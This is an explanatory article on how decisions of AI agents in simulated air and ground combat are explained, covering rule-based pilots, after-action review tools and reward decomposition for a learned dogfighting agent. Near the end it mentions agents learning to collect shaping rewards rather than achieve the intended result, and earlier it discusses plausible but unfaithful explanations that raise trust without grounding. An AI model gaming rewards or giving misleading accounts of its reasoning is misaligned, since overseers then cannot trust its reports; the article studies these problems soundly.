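# Explaining the Decisions of AI Agents in Simulated Air and Ground Combat

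## Wargame agents and the kinds of explanation

A combat simulation is a computer program that models aircraft, ships, vehicles or troops fighting one another, with rules for how they move, what they can detect and how much damage a hit does. Armed forces use these simulations to train officers, try out plans and compare weapons before buying them. Each side takes its orders from a person, a set of hand-written rules or, more recently, a trained neural network. Researchers call the software that gives the orders an agent. An agent's orders can puzzle people even when they are good, and since the 1990s researchers have looked for ways to explain them.

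Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* reserves the word "wargame" for games in which people make the decisions and respond to the consequences. If an automated system decides, the handbook calls the activity computer- or simulation-assisted analysis. People who build agents use the word more loosely. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, applies it to computer games in which AI might command one side, both sides, or only the individual units under a human commander.

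### Orders to units

An agent produces a stream of unit-level actions, each an order to one aircraft, vehicle or formation at one moment. In air combat, these are orders such as turn, accelerate or fire. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) distinguishes between low-level and high-level actions. A low-level agent works the throttle, rudder and other controls directly, while a high-level agent orders a new heading or a missile launch and leaves the flying to a separate controller.

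Many ground combat simulations divide the map into hexagons, and the player orders units to move to specific hexagons or attack specific enemies. Decisions can be infrequent. In Flashpoint Campaigns, a commercial land wargame that Goodman and colleagues examined, the player enters orders for all units at a few set points, then watches 15 to 30 minutes of simulated fighting and cannot intervene.

How easily an agent's decisions can be explained depends on how finely its actions are divided. A change of heading usually has a reason that a pilot would recognise, but a twitch of the rudder hardly does. A small order can still be important. Goodman and colleagues give the example of an infantry company that moves only a few metres, but out of a dense wood and onto an open plain in sight of the enemy.

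### Scripts and learned policies

A rule-based agent follows instructions that a person wrote, such as "fire if an enemy is within 5 km and a missile is ready." When the agent fires, its programmer can find the line responsible. Goodman and colleagues list being easy to debug and interpret among the advantages of hand-written scripts. Some rule-based agents of the 1990s could also answer questions about their own orders.

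A learned agent has no such line. It has a policy, a function that gives its action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. Reinforcement learning shapes the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. The policy is now usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers come from training. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, which Goodman and colleagues treat as one of the closest relatives of a wargame agent, had about 159 million of these numbers and took in around 16,000 inputs at every time step. All of the numbers can be inspected, but that doesn't help much in explaining the agent's decisions.

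Many agents combine the two designs. People write scripts such as "take cover" or "seek high ground", and the agent learns which script to run. One reason to combine them is that reinforcement learning does well in small combat simulations but often performs poorly in larger ones, according to *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025). A mixed agent is only partly readable, because anyone can read the scripts but the learned choice among them remains opaque.

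Learned agents have performed well in simulated air combat for some years. At the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one of them beat a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course 5–0 in simulated close-range gun fights. Training is slow, and the manoeuvring policies of Lockheed Martin's entry to the trials took nearly a month. Pierron and Lahire list 22 studies of air combat agents from 2019 to 2025, ten of them on combat beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and missiles. The simulations often make the agent's task easier. Half of the studies model no radar, and many pit identical aircraft against each other or assume perfect communication within a team. These simplifications limit what an explanation can cover. If an agent always receives the enemy's exact position, explaining its decisions cannot show how it would treat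 a doubtful radar contact. Only six of the 22 studies published their code, so outsiders could not recompute an explanation for most of these agents.

Work since the survey includes both simulated agents and agents that fly real aircraft. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes simulated agents that learn team tactics from reward and copy expert manoeuvres from a small set of demonstrations. DARPA (2026) reported in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 whose pilot could take back control with a switch. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in August the X-62, another modified F-16, used infrared data to steer itself into intercept positions against a T-38 jet. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, mock dogfights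 within visual range are now routine for AI, and longer ranges are the next step. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes simulation-trained agents already flying the Gripen E fighter in beyond-visual-range trials. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports the first beyond-visual-range tactics by uncrewed combat aircraft, which flew under Shield AI's Hivemind software. DARPA's programme manager for the F-16 flights still sees "many hard questions" about how well combat AI performs and how far to trust it.

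### One engagement in numbers

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning is easiest to see in a small case. The numbers here are invented.

A Blue fighter with one missile is 8 km behind a Red fighter. The **state** is the simulation's description of the situation, which includes the distance between the aircraft, their headings and speeds, and the number of missiles Blue has. Blue's possible **actions** are to accelerate towards Red, fire, or turn away. The **reward** is a score that the designers assign to events, here +10 for shooting Red down, −10 for losing Blue and −1 for launching the missile.

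Blue's missile hits 30% of the time when fired from 8 km. Moving one step closer raises this to 70%, but gives Red a 20% chance to turn and shoot Blue down first. Once Blue fires or turns away, it leaves unharmed and the engagement ends.

The **return** is the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less. A discount factor, written γ, does the shrinking. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its value. The **Q-value** of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. In the notation that Pierron and Lahire use, with the sum written out:

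Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Here π is the policy, s the state, a the action and r₀, r₁, r₂ the rewards at successive steps. E is the average over all chance outcomes. If Blue's policy is to fire as soon as it has closed in, the three Q-values are as follows.

| Order now | Working | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (and fire next step) | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0.9 × (−1 + 0.7 × 10) | 2.32 |
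| Fire | −1 + 0.3 × 10 | 2.00 |
| Turn away | 0 | 0.00 |

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value accelerates, but the margin is small. If Red's chance of the first shot were 23 per cent instead of 20, firing at once would be better. The designers' point values matter as much as the tactics. If a missile counted for 5 points instead of 1, Blue's best action would be to turn for home. Goodman and colleagues warn that badly balanced victory points can lead to implausible behaviour in this way. The explanation for Blue turning away may therefore lie in the scoring table and have little to do with Red.

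A trained agent also relies on estimates rather than the true chances. Its Q-values are estimated from many simulated fights and can be wrong.

### Kinds of explanation

A **local** explanation covers one decision, such as why Blue accelerated at a given moment. A **global** explanation covers behaviour across many situations, such as Blue's tendency to close in before it fires. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) adopt this distinction from the wider study of machine learning, along with a second, based on where the explanation comes from. An **intrinsic** explanation comes directly from the parts that produce the decision, as when a programmer points to the rule that triggered it. A **post-hoc** explanation comes after training, from a method that is not part of the policy.

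An explanation is easy to misclassify because the same display can accompany different decision methods. Suppose a screen shows Blue's three Q-values next to its order. If the agent picks the order with the highest value, those numbers determine its decision and the display is intrinsic. But most of the studies in Pierron and Lahire's table use actor–critic methods, in which one network (the actor) issues the order and another (the critic) estimates values to stabilize training. A critic's number may agree with the order without having produced it.

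A **surrogate** is a simpler model that researchers fit to imitate a policy and then examine in its place. For example, they might fit the rule "beyond 5 km accelerate, otherwise fire" to a few thousand of Blue's recorded orders. Even if the rule matches nearly all of those orders, it describes the surrogate rather than Blue's policy, as Milani and colleagues point out. It may also fail in new situations, because the recordings include only those Blue encountered.

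A **counterfactual** is a statement of what would have happened if the situation or the action had been different. The two cases require different methods. An analyst can answer "Would Blue have fired if Red had been closer?" with only the policy and an altered state. To answer "Would Blue have survived if it had fired?", the analyst has to run the simulation forward from that moment, probably many times, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

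None of these terms has an entirely settled definition. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) found no consensus on what explainable reinforcement learning is and no standard way to evaluate it.

For trust, the most important property of an explanation is **faithfulness**, the degree to which it describes what produced the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper is about language software, but the distinction also applies to other kinds of model.

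Suppose a text generator has learned from pilots' comments on recorded fights. When Blue accelerates, the generator prints, "Closing in, because Red is facing away and has not seen us." An experienced pilot would find this plausible. But suppose Blue's network receives Red's heading but in practice responds only to distance, so Blue would have closed in even if Red had been pointing straight at it. The explanation then makes tactical sense but misdescribes the policy, and a pilot who believes it will trust Blue even when Red is facing it, which is when Blue is most likely to be shot down. Milani and colleagues caution against such rationalisations because they can raise trust without any grounding in how the agent decides.

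Turning Red around in the simulator and checking whether the order changes can catch this particular error, but it tests only one input with all the others held fixed. Faithfulness in general is harder to test. Nobody can directly observe a network's "reasons" and compare them with the explanation, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary from one task or model to another.

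### Readers and their questions

In 2016 slides for its explainable AI programme, DARPA (2025) lists what a user would want to ask a system: why it did that, why not something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes this user as an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. That fits an operator who sees Blue's order on a screen and must accept or overrule it, perhaps within seconds. Operators ask why the system gave this order and not another, and what would change it. It is very useful for them to know that "fire" came within a third of a point of "accelerate".

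The developer who trained Blue is a machine-learning expert and mostly wants to know when the agent will fail and what to change in the training. If the agent plays the enemy in an exercise, the trainees will want to know from their instructor afterwards why the enemy came round their left flank. They need an answer in tactical terms, and a false one would teach them the wrong lesson.

An analyst runs a scenario hundreds or thousands of times to learn about a plan or a weapon, and Goodman and colleagues regard the analyst as the end user of a wargame. Analysts care less about one order than about the points where games branch. For example, a lucky missile might sink Blue's only aircraft carrier early in 2 to 5 per cent of games. That risk may be the most useful finding of the study, and it is easy to miss in the data.

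Goodman and colleagues describe three ways for analysts to learn from games played by agents when exploring new equipment or tactics. Analysts can watch the trained agents play. They can also gather statistics on many games, which reveals patterns but does not directly show why they occur. Or the software can log every action the agent considered at each step, together with its value, which Goodman and colleagues call plan interrogation. In the engagement above, the log would hold 2.32, 2.00 and 0.00. The top two values are close even though the two orders have very different consequences, and analysts want to find decision points like this.

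The log would not show which features of the state made accelerating look better. Goodman and colleagues concede that plan interrogation gives no direct evidence of why an agent decided as it did, so they add feature perturbation, which means altering the inputs one at a time to see which of them change the decision. In their summary, they nonetheless rate explainability as desirable rather than essential. That rating is hard to reconcile with their discussion of concept development, where they name interpreting the results as the main difficulty. It is also hard to reconcile with the question they use to introduce the subject, which is whether an agent attacked a ship because it believed the ship carried a certain weapon, and whether it would have held off otherwise. Changing the weapon in the agent's input and asking for its order again would at least begin to answer that question, which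 watching the game, counting the attacks and logging their values would not.

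## Rule-based pilots and soldiers that answered questions

As early as 1994, a program called Debrief explained the decisions of simulated fighter pilots by altering their input and having them decide again. The pilots ran entirely on hand-written rules. They came from TacAir-Soar, which the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California built with DARPA funding so that large exercises could include aircraft that needed no human operator.

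Johnson argues in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* that printing the hand-written rules that fired, the obvious way to explain an agent's decision, tends to fail. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical TacAir-Soar run, and a printout would be full of programming detail but omit the tactical knowledge behind the rules. Debrief bypassed the rules and experimented on the decision itself.

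### Replaying a pilot's decision

Johnson's example is a combat air patrol. A fighter is flying a loop and scanning for enemy aircraft when an unknown aircraft, or "bogey", appears on its radar. An E-2C, a radar plane that watches the airspace for the fighters, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys the bogey with a missile and resumes its patrol.

Real pilots are debriefed after a mission like this, and Debrief let a user question the simulated pilot in the same way. The user chose a type of question from a menu and pointed to the event it concerned. If the user asked for a description of the whole mission, Debrief listed short statements, and the user could select any of them to ask a further question. In the example, the user selects "I started using my weapons" and asks why.

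TacAir-Soar ran on Soar, a general problem-solving program that is also a theory of human thinking. A Soar agent stores its state as a list of attributes with values, so the bogey's intention could have the value "known hostile". The agent repeatedly selects and applies an operator, which is a step such as Employ-Weapons. If-then rules propose, rank and carry out the operators.

Debrief first had to rebuild the state at the moment the pilot chose Employ-Weapons, using changes it had saved during the flight. It had recorded each operator that its designers had marked as explainable, together with every attribute value that had changed since the previous record.

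Debrief then copied the rebuilt state into a simulation with no connection to the aircraft's sensors or controls, and replayed the decision by running the pilot's rules on the copy. The rules selected Employ-Weapons again, which confirmed that the rebuilt state could account for the decision. This check could fail because an operator sometimes changed the state before Debrief had saved it. When that happened, Debrief went back to the previous state and looked for a combination of the two states in which the rules would select the operator.

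After that came the experiments. Write D(s) for the operator that the rules select in state s, and s∖x for the same state without attribute x. Debrief counted x as a factor in the decision if

D(s∖x) ≠ D(s).

If the attribute's value was an object with its own attributes, as the bogey was, Debrief removed those one by one too. Debrief ran seven replays for Employ-Weapons, two to establish that the bogey mattered and five to find out which facts about it did. The pilot had used its weapons because the rules of engagement allowed an attack, it had already chosen its intercept geometry (its path of approach), and it had contact with a bogey that was known to be hostile and was the main threat.

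When a removal led the rules to select a different operator, Debrief also kept that result, so it could add to its answer that, in slightly different circumstances, the pilot might have flown towards the bogey to shorten the distance. A user who wants to know what else the agent could have done gets at least one alternative from the agent's own rules.

The user could then ask about a belief, such as the pilot's conclusion that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief searched back to the state in which the belief arose, found the operator that produced it and ran the same kind of test. It listed three factors: the bogey was known to be hostile, electronic means had identified it, and the E-2C had confirmed the identification. Debrief counted a factor only if its absence changed the result, so an instructor could conclude that this pilot would not have believed the rules allowed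 an attack on its own electronic identification alone, which watching the engagement would not reveal.

Soar also stored the result of each replay as a new rule, so a later question about a similar weapons decision needed fewer replays, or none if the same factors applied. Johnson left it to future experiments to measure how far this learning carried over between missions.

Debrief gave local, post-hoc explanations without using a surrogate. It ran the rules that had made the decision, which is a strong reason to consider its answers faithful. However, the designers had to specify which attributes Debrief should record, and it could never identify any other attribute as a factor. Johnson also reports that Debrief could miss a reason that was the absence of something. If a pilot attacked partly because no friendly aircraft was nearby, there might be no attribute to remove. Programmers could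 get around this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown" wherever information was missing.

Removing attributes one at a time can also miss ones that mattered, a problem Johnson doesn't discuss. Suppose the rules had accepted either the electronic identification or the E-2C's report alone. With both present, removing either one would leave the decision unchanged, so Debrief would list neither, even though the pilot needed at least one of them to attack. The replays also stopped at the decision. They could show that the pilot would have chosen differently, but not whether it would have survived, because the copy wasn't connected to the simulator that moved the aircraft and missiles.

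By the time of Johnson's paper, Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event in fights of one aircraft against one or two. US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried it and, according to Johnson, found the explanations extremely helpful for judging the simulated pilots and building confidence in them. Johnson gives no scores and no comparison with pilots who did without explanations, so this is encouragement from interested experts rather than a measured effect. It is more informative that the pilots kept wanting to question statements inside the explanations, which is why Johnson added the questions about beliefs.

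### Questioning soldiers from the replay

In Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army captains, a player gives orders to platoons and then watches individual soldiers do things that nobody explicitly ordered. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) feared that players would feel their orders had no effect, or would blame the software for their own failures. They called their solution "explainable artificial intelligence". In *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) credit them with coining the term.

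The player commands a light infantry company of about 120 soldiers in a copy of the Army's urban combat training site at Fort Benning. The software controls as many as 200 entities, including up to 80 civilians and opposing soldiers. Before the mission the player gives each platoon a task for each phase, such as clearing a building. During the mission the player sees only what the company's captain would see, and the captain may be some distance from the fighting.

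Two programs turn the orders into behaviour. One breaks each task into smaller ones. To clear a building, it sends one squad to secure the perimeter and the others to assault, then divides the assault into floors, the floors into rooms, and each room into movements for individual soldiers. The other handles reflexes such as returning fire and taking cover, and has to keep up with a simulation that updates at least 30 times a second. A soldier running across a street may therefore be carrying out a step four levels below the player's order, or may be reacting to a shot without following any order.

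The software logged five kinds of event for use in the explanations. Each time a soldier fired, it recorded the weapon, the range, the shooter and target, the chance of a hit and the effect. It also recorded when a unit formed, when a unit changed, when a unit received a task and when a task's status changed. A mission lasted between 30 minutes and two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of records.

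The player saw this material in the after-action review, the military practice of going back over an exercise to establish what happened, why, and what to change. In Full Spectrum Command the player could replay the mission from any angle, with a timeline along the bottom of the screen. Marks on the timeline showed when a friendly soldier, an enemy or a civilian was killed or wounded, when each friendly unit first made contact with the enemy, and when each platoon's tasks started and ended. Clusters of marks often indicated the moments most worth discussing. Researchers later adapted the after-action review to learned agents.

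At any moment in the replay, the player could click on a friendly soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon, covering its task, its progress on that task, its division into squads, its casualties and its ammunition. The software answered by filling in sentence templates from the log. A player who wondered why a squad was standing idle outside a building could learn that its assault was "waiting" while another squad secured the perimeter.

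None of the five questions was about why a platoon did something. Unlike Debrief, the system did not replay decisions under altered conditions, so it could report what a platoon was doing but could not test what had led to it. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge that it could not answer a trainee who asked, "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?", because the task definition contained the order of the two steps but not the reason for it. They considered having programmers write a reason into every task, but that would add work whenever someone changed a task. They preferred a planner that would derive the steps from basic tactical principles, because the same derivation could also supply the reasons.

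Early versions also answered questions about squads and fire teams (the smallest groups, of about four soldiers). The developers removed these answers partly to keep captains thinking about platoons, which is reasonable in a trainer. They also removed them because the answers revealed departures from Army doctrine that weren't apparent to someone watching the soldiers. A validator would want explanations to expose such faults, so the removal gave trainees a tidier picture but took away the most useful part for anyone checking the software.

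The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003. Of the soldiers who used it, 88 per cent rated its fidelity "excellent" or "adequate", 60 per cent thought it had high training value, and 18 per cent saw little or none. The published results did not mention the explanations given by the game's clickable soldiers, so these figures don't show whether the explanations helped.

### Missing reasons in OneSAF

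Debrief depended on Soar, and the Full Spectrum Command system depended on that game's own code. The University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, which had co-developed the game, next tried to build an explanation system that could work with many simulators. It started with OneSAF, an Army simulation of tactical combat. Users picked a moment, a soldier and a question.

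*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, shows how a trainee might use the software. The trainee learns that an opposing soldier called Gligoric was unhurt at 2:26 on the simulation clock and dead by 4:16. The trainee then goes back to 2:32 and asks about the target of Private Evans, who leads a team ordered to clear a room in a post office. The answer is someone 125 metres north-north-east of the room's door. The trainee may suspect that Evans's team killed Gligoric, but the software does not connect the two events, and a trainee who never thinks to question Evans will miss the connection. Lane and colleagues note that research offers only marginal evidence that people learn from such unguided discovery, and they had begun to design an automated tutor to guide it.

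The answers were good on who, what, where and when, but weaker on why. In *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues give the example of a fire team clearing a room. The team lines up outside, one soldier throws in a grenade, and the team enters after the explosion. Any infantry officer would know that the grenade is meant to suppress enemy fire, but OneSAF had no record of that purpose.

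| Question the system could not answer | What the simulation did not provide |
|---|---|
| Why did you throw a grenade into the room? | The purpose of the throw, which the task contained only as a step |
| What else could you have done to suppress enemy fire? | Other behaviours that would serve the same purpose |
| Why didn't you use non-direct fire? | A readable statement of the conditions each behaviour requires |
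| Why are these two soldiers the first ones in? | The reasoning that set the order of entry, which lay inside Java code |

A programmer could have worked out the order of entry from the Java code, but the explanation system could not read that code. The grenade throw was harder to explain because the person who wrote the task had a purpose in mind but wrote only the throw into the behaviour.

Soldiers in OneSAF also fired without being ordered to. A separate piece of code aimed and fired whenever a soldier perceived an enemy, had ammunition and had permission under the rules of engagement. Core and colleagues argue persuasively that explanations could help find programming errors. Suppose a programmer has forgotten to make a rifleman check its rules of engagement. Someone watching the simulation may wait a long time for a run in which the rifleman fires when the rules forbid it, but questioning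 the rifleman about a single shot could reveal the missing check at once. The OneSAF system could not carry out this test, because the firing code did not record why a soldier fired.

Gomboc and colleagues list 18 questions that their system could answer for OneSAF, Full Spectrum Command or both. None of them is a why-question.

Some of the answers it did give could be wrong, because OneSAF did not log which task a unit was carrying out. The researchers instead noted the phases of the mission by hand and matched them to the original plan. If the enemy forced a unit to withdraw, the system could then name a task that the unit had abandoned. The raw logs could also be misleading. In one sample from Full Spectrum Command, a task appears and then changes four times within two thousandths of a second. The program was only filling in the details of one task, but a system that read the log literally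 would report that the soldier kept switching tasks.

Core and colleagues describe the work involved when researchers supply missing reasons by hand. An expert writes a separate description of each behaviour's goals, preconditions and effects, which the system uses to generate explanations. This works even when the simulator's code is unreadable. But whenever a behaviour changes, someone must also update its description. If they forget, the system will explain a tactic that the soldiers no longer use, and the explanation will sound as sensible as before. Importing the reasons directly from the simulator avoids this problem, provided that the simulator contains them.

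The same group got a later trainer to answer some why-questions. In it, an Army captain must persuade a simulated doctor to move a clinic. The doctor's actions had stated preconditions and effects, and the researchers attached English phrases to the rules that governed the doctor's trust. A trainee who asked why the negotiation had failed learned that the doctor no longer trusted the captain, and could then find out which remark had lost that trust. Connecting the explanation system also exposed bugs in the doctor's model of actions.

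The OneSAF version never reached that stage in the published accounts. *Explaining Intelligent Behavior in Military Simulations for Analysis and Tutoring*, by van Lent, Core and colleagues, describes both it and the Full Spectrum Command version as proofs of concept. The researchers had compiled more than a hundred types of question from recordings of real after-action reviews, talks with experts and work with the RAND Corporation, so they knew what people wanted to ask. In 2006, Core and colleagues were still planning an evaluation with the Army Research Institute.

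### What a readable rule leaves open

One attraction of the newer designs that put scripted units under a learned commander is that people can trace an order to the rules that fired. But someone who reads a rule may still not know why its author wrote it.

TacAir-Soar's developers dealt with this by hyperlinking its rules to the military doctrine, supporting documents and expert interviews they came from, as Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison describe in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*. Such a record would help in cases like one at a 1998 demonstration, where a human pilot ordered a simulated wingman to turn to heading 270. The wingman acknowledged the order, held its course and asked for an authentication code. It had drifted out of sight of its leader, and theatre procedure required pilots to verify unknown directives. A pilot who knew the rule but not the procedure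 behind it might have taken this for a fault.

Interactions between rules are harder to document. In Soar, every rule whose conditions hold fires at once, and many rules only add a preference for or against some operator, so often no single rule determines the choice. Debrief handled this well for a single decision because its replays ran all the rules together, but the replays could not show how the rules would combine in situations the pilot had not yet faced.

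A decision can be explained correctly and still be a bad one. In RoadRunner 98, an Air Force training exercise, TacAir-Soar aircraft flew more than 200 sorties over five days alongside people in simulators. Their missions were to suppress air defences and bomb airfields. During the first two days they shot down more aircraft than the trainees did. Nielsen and colleagues count this as a good sign for the software but a bad one for the missions, because the aircraft were too busy chasing enemy fighters to attack their targets. The air defences they failed to suppress would then probably destroy the bombers that followed. Debrief could have explained any one of those kills, and the explanation would have looked sound, since the aircraft had attacked a hostile plane, within the rules of engagement, on a suitable approach. The problem appears only when someone asks what the aircraft should have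 been doing instead. The software's rules were also only part of the cause, since the aircraft almost always reached their targets once the trainees had improved.

Experts who watched TacAir-Soar in these exercises wanted to see more of what went into its decisions, so the developers built a display of each pilot's picture of the situation and its current goals. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt added written explanations to the display in *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006). They criticise Debrief for being tied to the agent and slowing it down. Their explanations came from a separate program that combined a record of the pilot's behaviour with a hand-built description of the pilot's design and its rationale. This made the method easier to move to other agents, but the explanations were based less directly on the rules that had produced the decision.

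They also ran the only controlled comparison among these projects. Six software testers and six engineers who had programmed such agents read a description of a correct intercept and then judged three recorded ones. The pilot flew correctly in one recording, chose the wrong missile in another, and began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed in the third. Half the participants had the explanations and half had a reduced display.

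Both groups were good at detecting mistakes that showed in the pilot's flying. When the pilot took the right action, or nearly the right one, for the wrong reasons, the error was subtle or impossible to see. People with the explanations detected errors more consistently and described the pilot's reasoning better. They were also more accurate about times and distances. However, some of the advantage may have come from having more readings on the screen, because the reduced display left out the enemy's range and bearing and the mission milestones as well as the explanations. Taylor and colleagues report no scores, and with six people in each group the result is only suggestive. They also wanted air combat experts to take part, but none were available.

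## A single fighter explained by its expected rewards

A fighter agent that has learned by trial and error has no rules to replay or link to doctrine. But it has a reward written by a person, which usually adds together scores for several things that person wanted. If the agent learns to forecast each score separately, people can read the forecasts as reasons for its actions. For example, the fighter turned left because it predicted that this would put it behind the enemy.

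Researchers call this reward decomposition. Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues applied it to air combat in a two-page paper, *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023), and the group followed this in 2024 with a long study of one simulated dogfight. The group wanted to know why the superiority of an earlier agent of theirs varied from one kind of position to another when it fought copies of itself. The positions were symmetrical, so neither side should have had an edge.

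### A dogfight on a flat plane

The earlier agent flew in three dimensions. The group used two in the 2024 study, partly to make the agent's decisions easier to interpret, so each aircraft has only a position, a heading and a speed between 100 and 250 metres per second.

At every step the agent chooses one of nine actions, each combining a speed change (slow down, hold speed or speed up) with a left turn, a right turn or no turn. With one action, the agent can request a change of at most 10 metres per second in speed and 20 degrees in heading. None of the actions fires a weapon.

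The group gave the agent only relative measurements, such as the distance to the enemy and the angles between the two aircraft, to approximate what a pilot can perceive. The reward also depends on two of these angles. The antenna train angle is zero when the agent points straight at the enemy and 180 degrees when it points straight away. The aspect angle is zero when the enemy is flying directly away from the agent, with the agent behind it, and 180 degrees when the enemy is pointing at the agent.

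The reward at each step is a weighted sum:

R = 0.4 × pointing + 0.4 × behind + 0.2 × distance

"Pointing" is highest when the agent faces the enemy, and "behind" is highest when the agent is on the enemy's tail. "Distance" rewards the agent for being close enough to shoot but not so close that it endangers its own aircraft. The group took the range limits from the AlphaDogfight Trials.

All three rewards are for position and none is for winning, so an explanation built from them can describe only position. If the agent had learned another habit, such as saving speed for later, it would show only through its effect on the pointing, behind and distance rewards.

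### Three forecasts and one decision

An ordinary Q-learning agent learns one Q-value for each action, which mixes the three rewards together. The group trained three neural networks instead, one for each reward. Write c for pointing, behind or distance, and r_c for that part of the reward with its weight included. Then:

Q_c(s, a) = E[ r_c,0 + γr_c,1 + γ²r_c,2 + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Q(s, a) = Q_pointing(s, a) + Q_behind(s, a) + Q_distance(s, a)

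π(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s, a)

The split loses nothing, because a return is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

This makes the explanation intrinsic, since the three numbers on the screen are the ones whose sum selects the order. It also requires designers to build the explanation in before training. Someone with a finished agent that uses a single Q-value would have to train new networks to get it.

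The method fits agents that choose by Q-value, but most learned air combat agents use actor–critic methods. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows how to split the value estimates of many actor–critic agents in the same way. But the components then describe only the critic's estimate, while the actor selects the order.

Even in the intrinsic version, each component is a neural network, so a high pointing value does not show whether the network responded to the enemy's heading, distance or both. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) therefore looks at reward decomposition alongside saliency maps, which mark the inputs that most affect a network's output.

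These explanations also require a reward divided into parts that mean something to the reader. Saldiran's group designed its reward that way. When a reward wasn't designed that way, *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model read the reward code used in training and rewrite it to return each part separately.

### Why the largest forecast may not be the reason

The group's local display has 27 numbers, one for each of the three rewards under each of the nine actions. In the published example, the enemy is in front of the agent and within firing range, and the agent chooses to slow down and turn right. The group explains this choice by pointing out that the pointing and behind values were higher than the distance value. In other words, the agent expected this action to point its nose more directly at the enemy while keeping it behind the enemy.

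This is doubtful, because the other eight actions had values close to those of the chosen action for every reward. That surprised the researchers, who had expected speeding up and turning right to score lower because it would carry the agent out in front of the enemy. If the values for pointing and behind are large whatever the agent does, their size cannot explain why it preferred one action to another.

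It is normal for different orders to have somewhat similar expected rewards. The agent gives a new order at the next step and can undo most of a turn, so one order often makes little difference to a long sum of rewards. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) found an example in the Atari game Seaquest by splitting the expected reward by time step. The forecasts for firing and doing nothing differed by one positive spike and one negative spike, then converged. Giving away a good position in a dogfight ought to lower the expected reward by more than that, so the researchers had reason to be surprised.

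Suppose the fighter is choosing between two actions, with these invented values:

| | Pointing | Behind | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Action B | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| A minus B | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The agent chooses A because of distance, even though the distance column has the smallest values in the table. Without that column, B would score higher, by 8.2 to 8.0. Pointing supplies more than half of A's total, but it is worth exactly as much under B, so removing it would not change the choice. A display that highlights the largest component would therefore wrongly give pointing as the reason.

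The designers can make the mismatch as large as they like without changing the agent's behaviour. If they add 1 point to the pointing reward at every step, whatever the agent does, then in a fight with no end and with γ = 0.9, the pointing value of every action rises by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. The pointing value is then much larger than the values for the other two rewards in every situation.

In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, had already proposed a remedy, which is to subtract. Their "reward difference explanation" for preferring action a₁ to action a₂ is the list of differences

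Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂),

which is the bottom row of the table. A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. Anything that the two actions have in common cancels out, including the 10-point bonus.

The list gets long when an agent has many rewards, and OpenAI's Dota 2 agent had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a "minimal sufficient explanation". They add up all the disadvantages of a₁, then find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. In the table the disadvantages total 0.2, and the advantage in distance outweighs them by itself. They then find the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every advantage in that set necessary, which here is "behind". An operator could read the result as "A is better for distance, which outweighs a slightly worse position behind the enemy".

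They tried this on a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The game's designers gave the agent points for landing safely, a penalty for crashing, and smaller "shaping" rewards to guide its learning, such as for low speed and getting closer to the pad. Near the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the agent's preference for firing the main engine came almost entirely from the shaping rewards. This is useful to developers because an agent can learn to collect shaping rewards instead of achieving the result they were meant to encourage. The fighter's three rewards are all shaping rewards, so comparing them can never explain a decision in terms of the fight's outcome.

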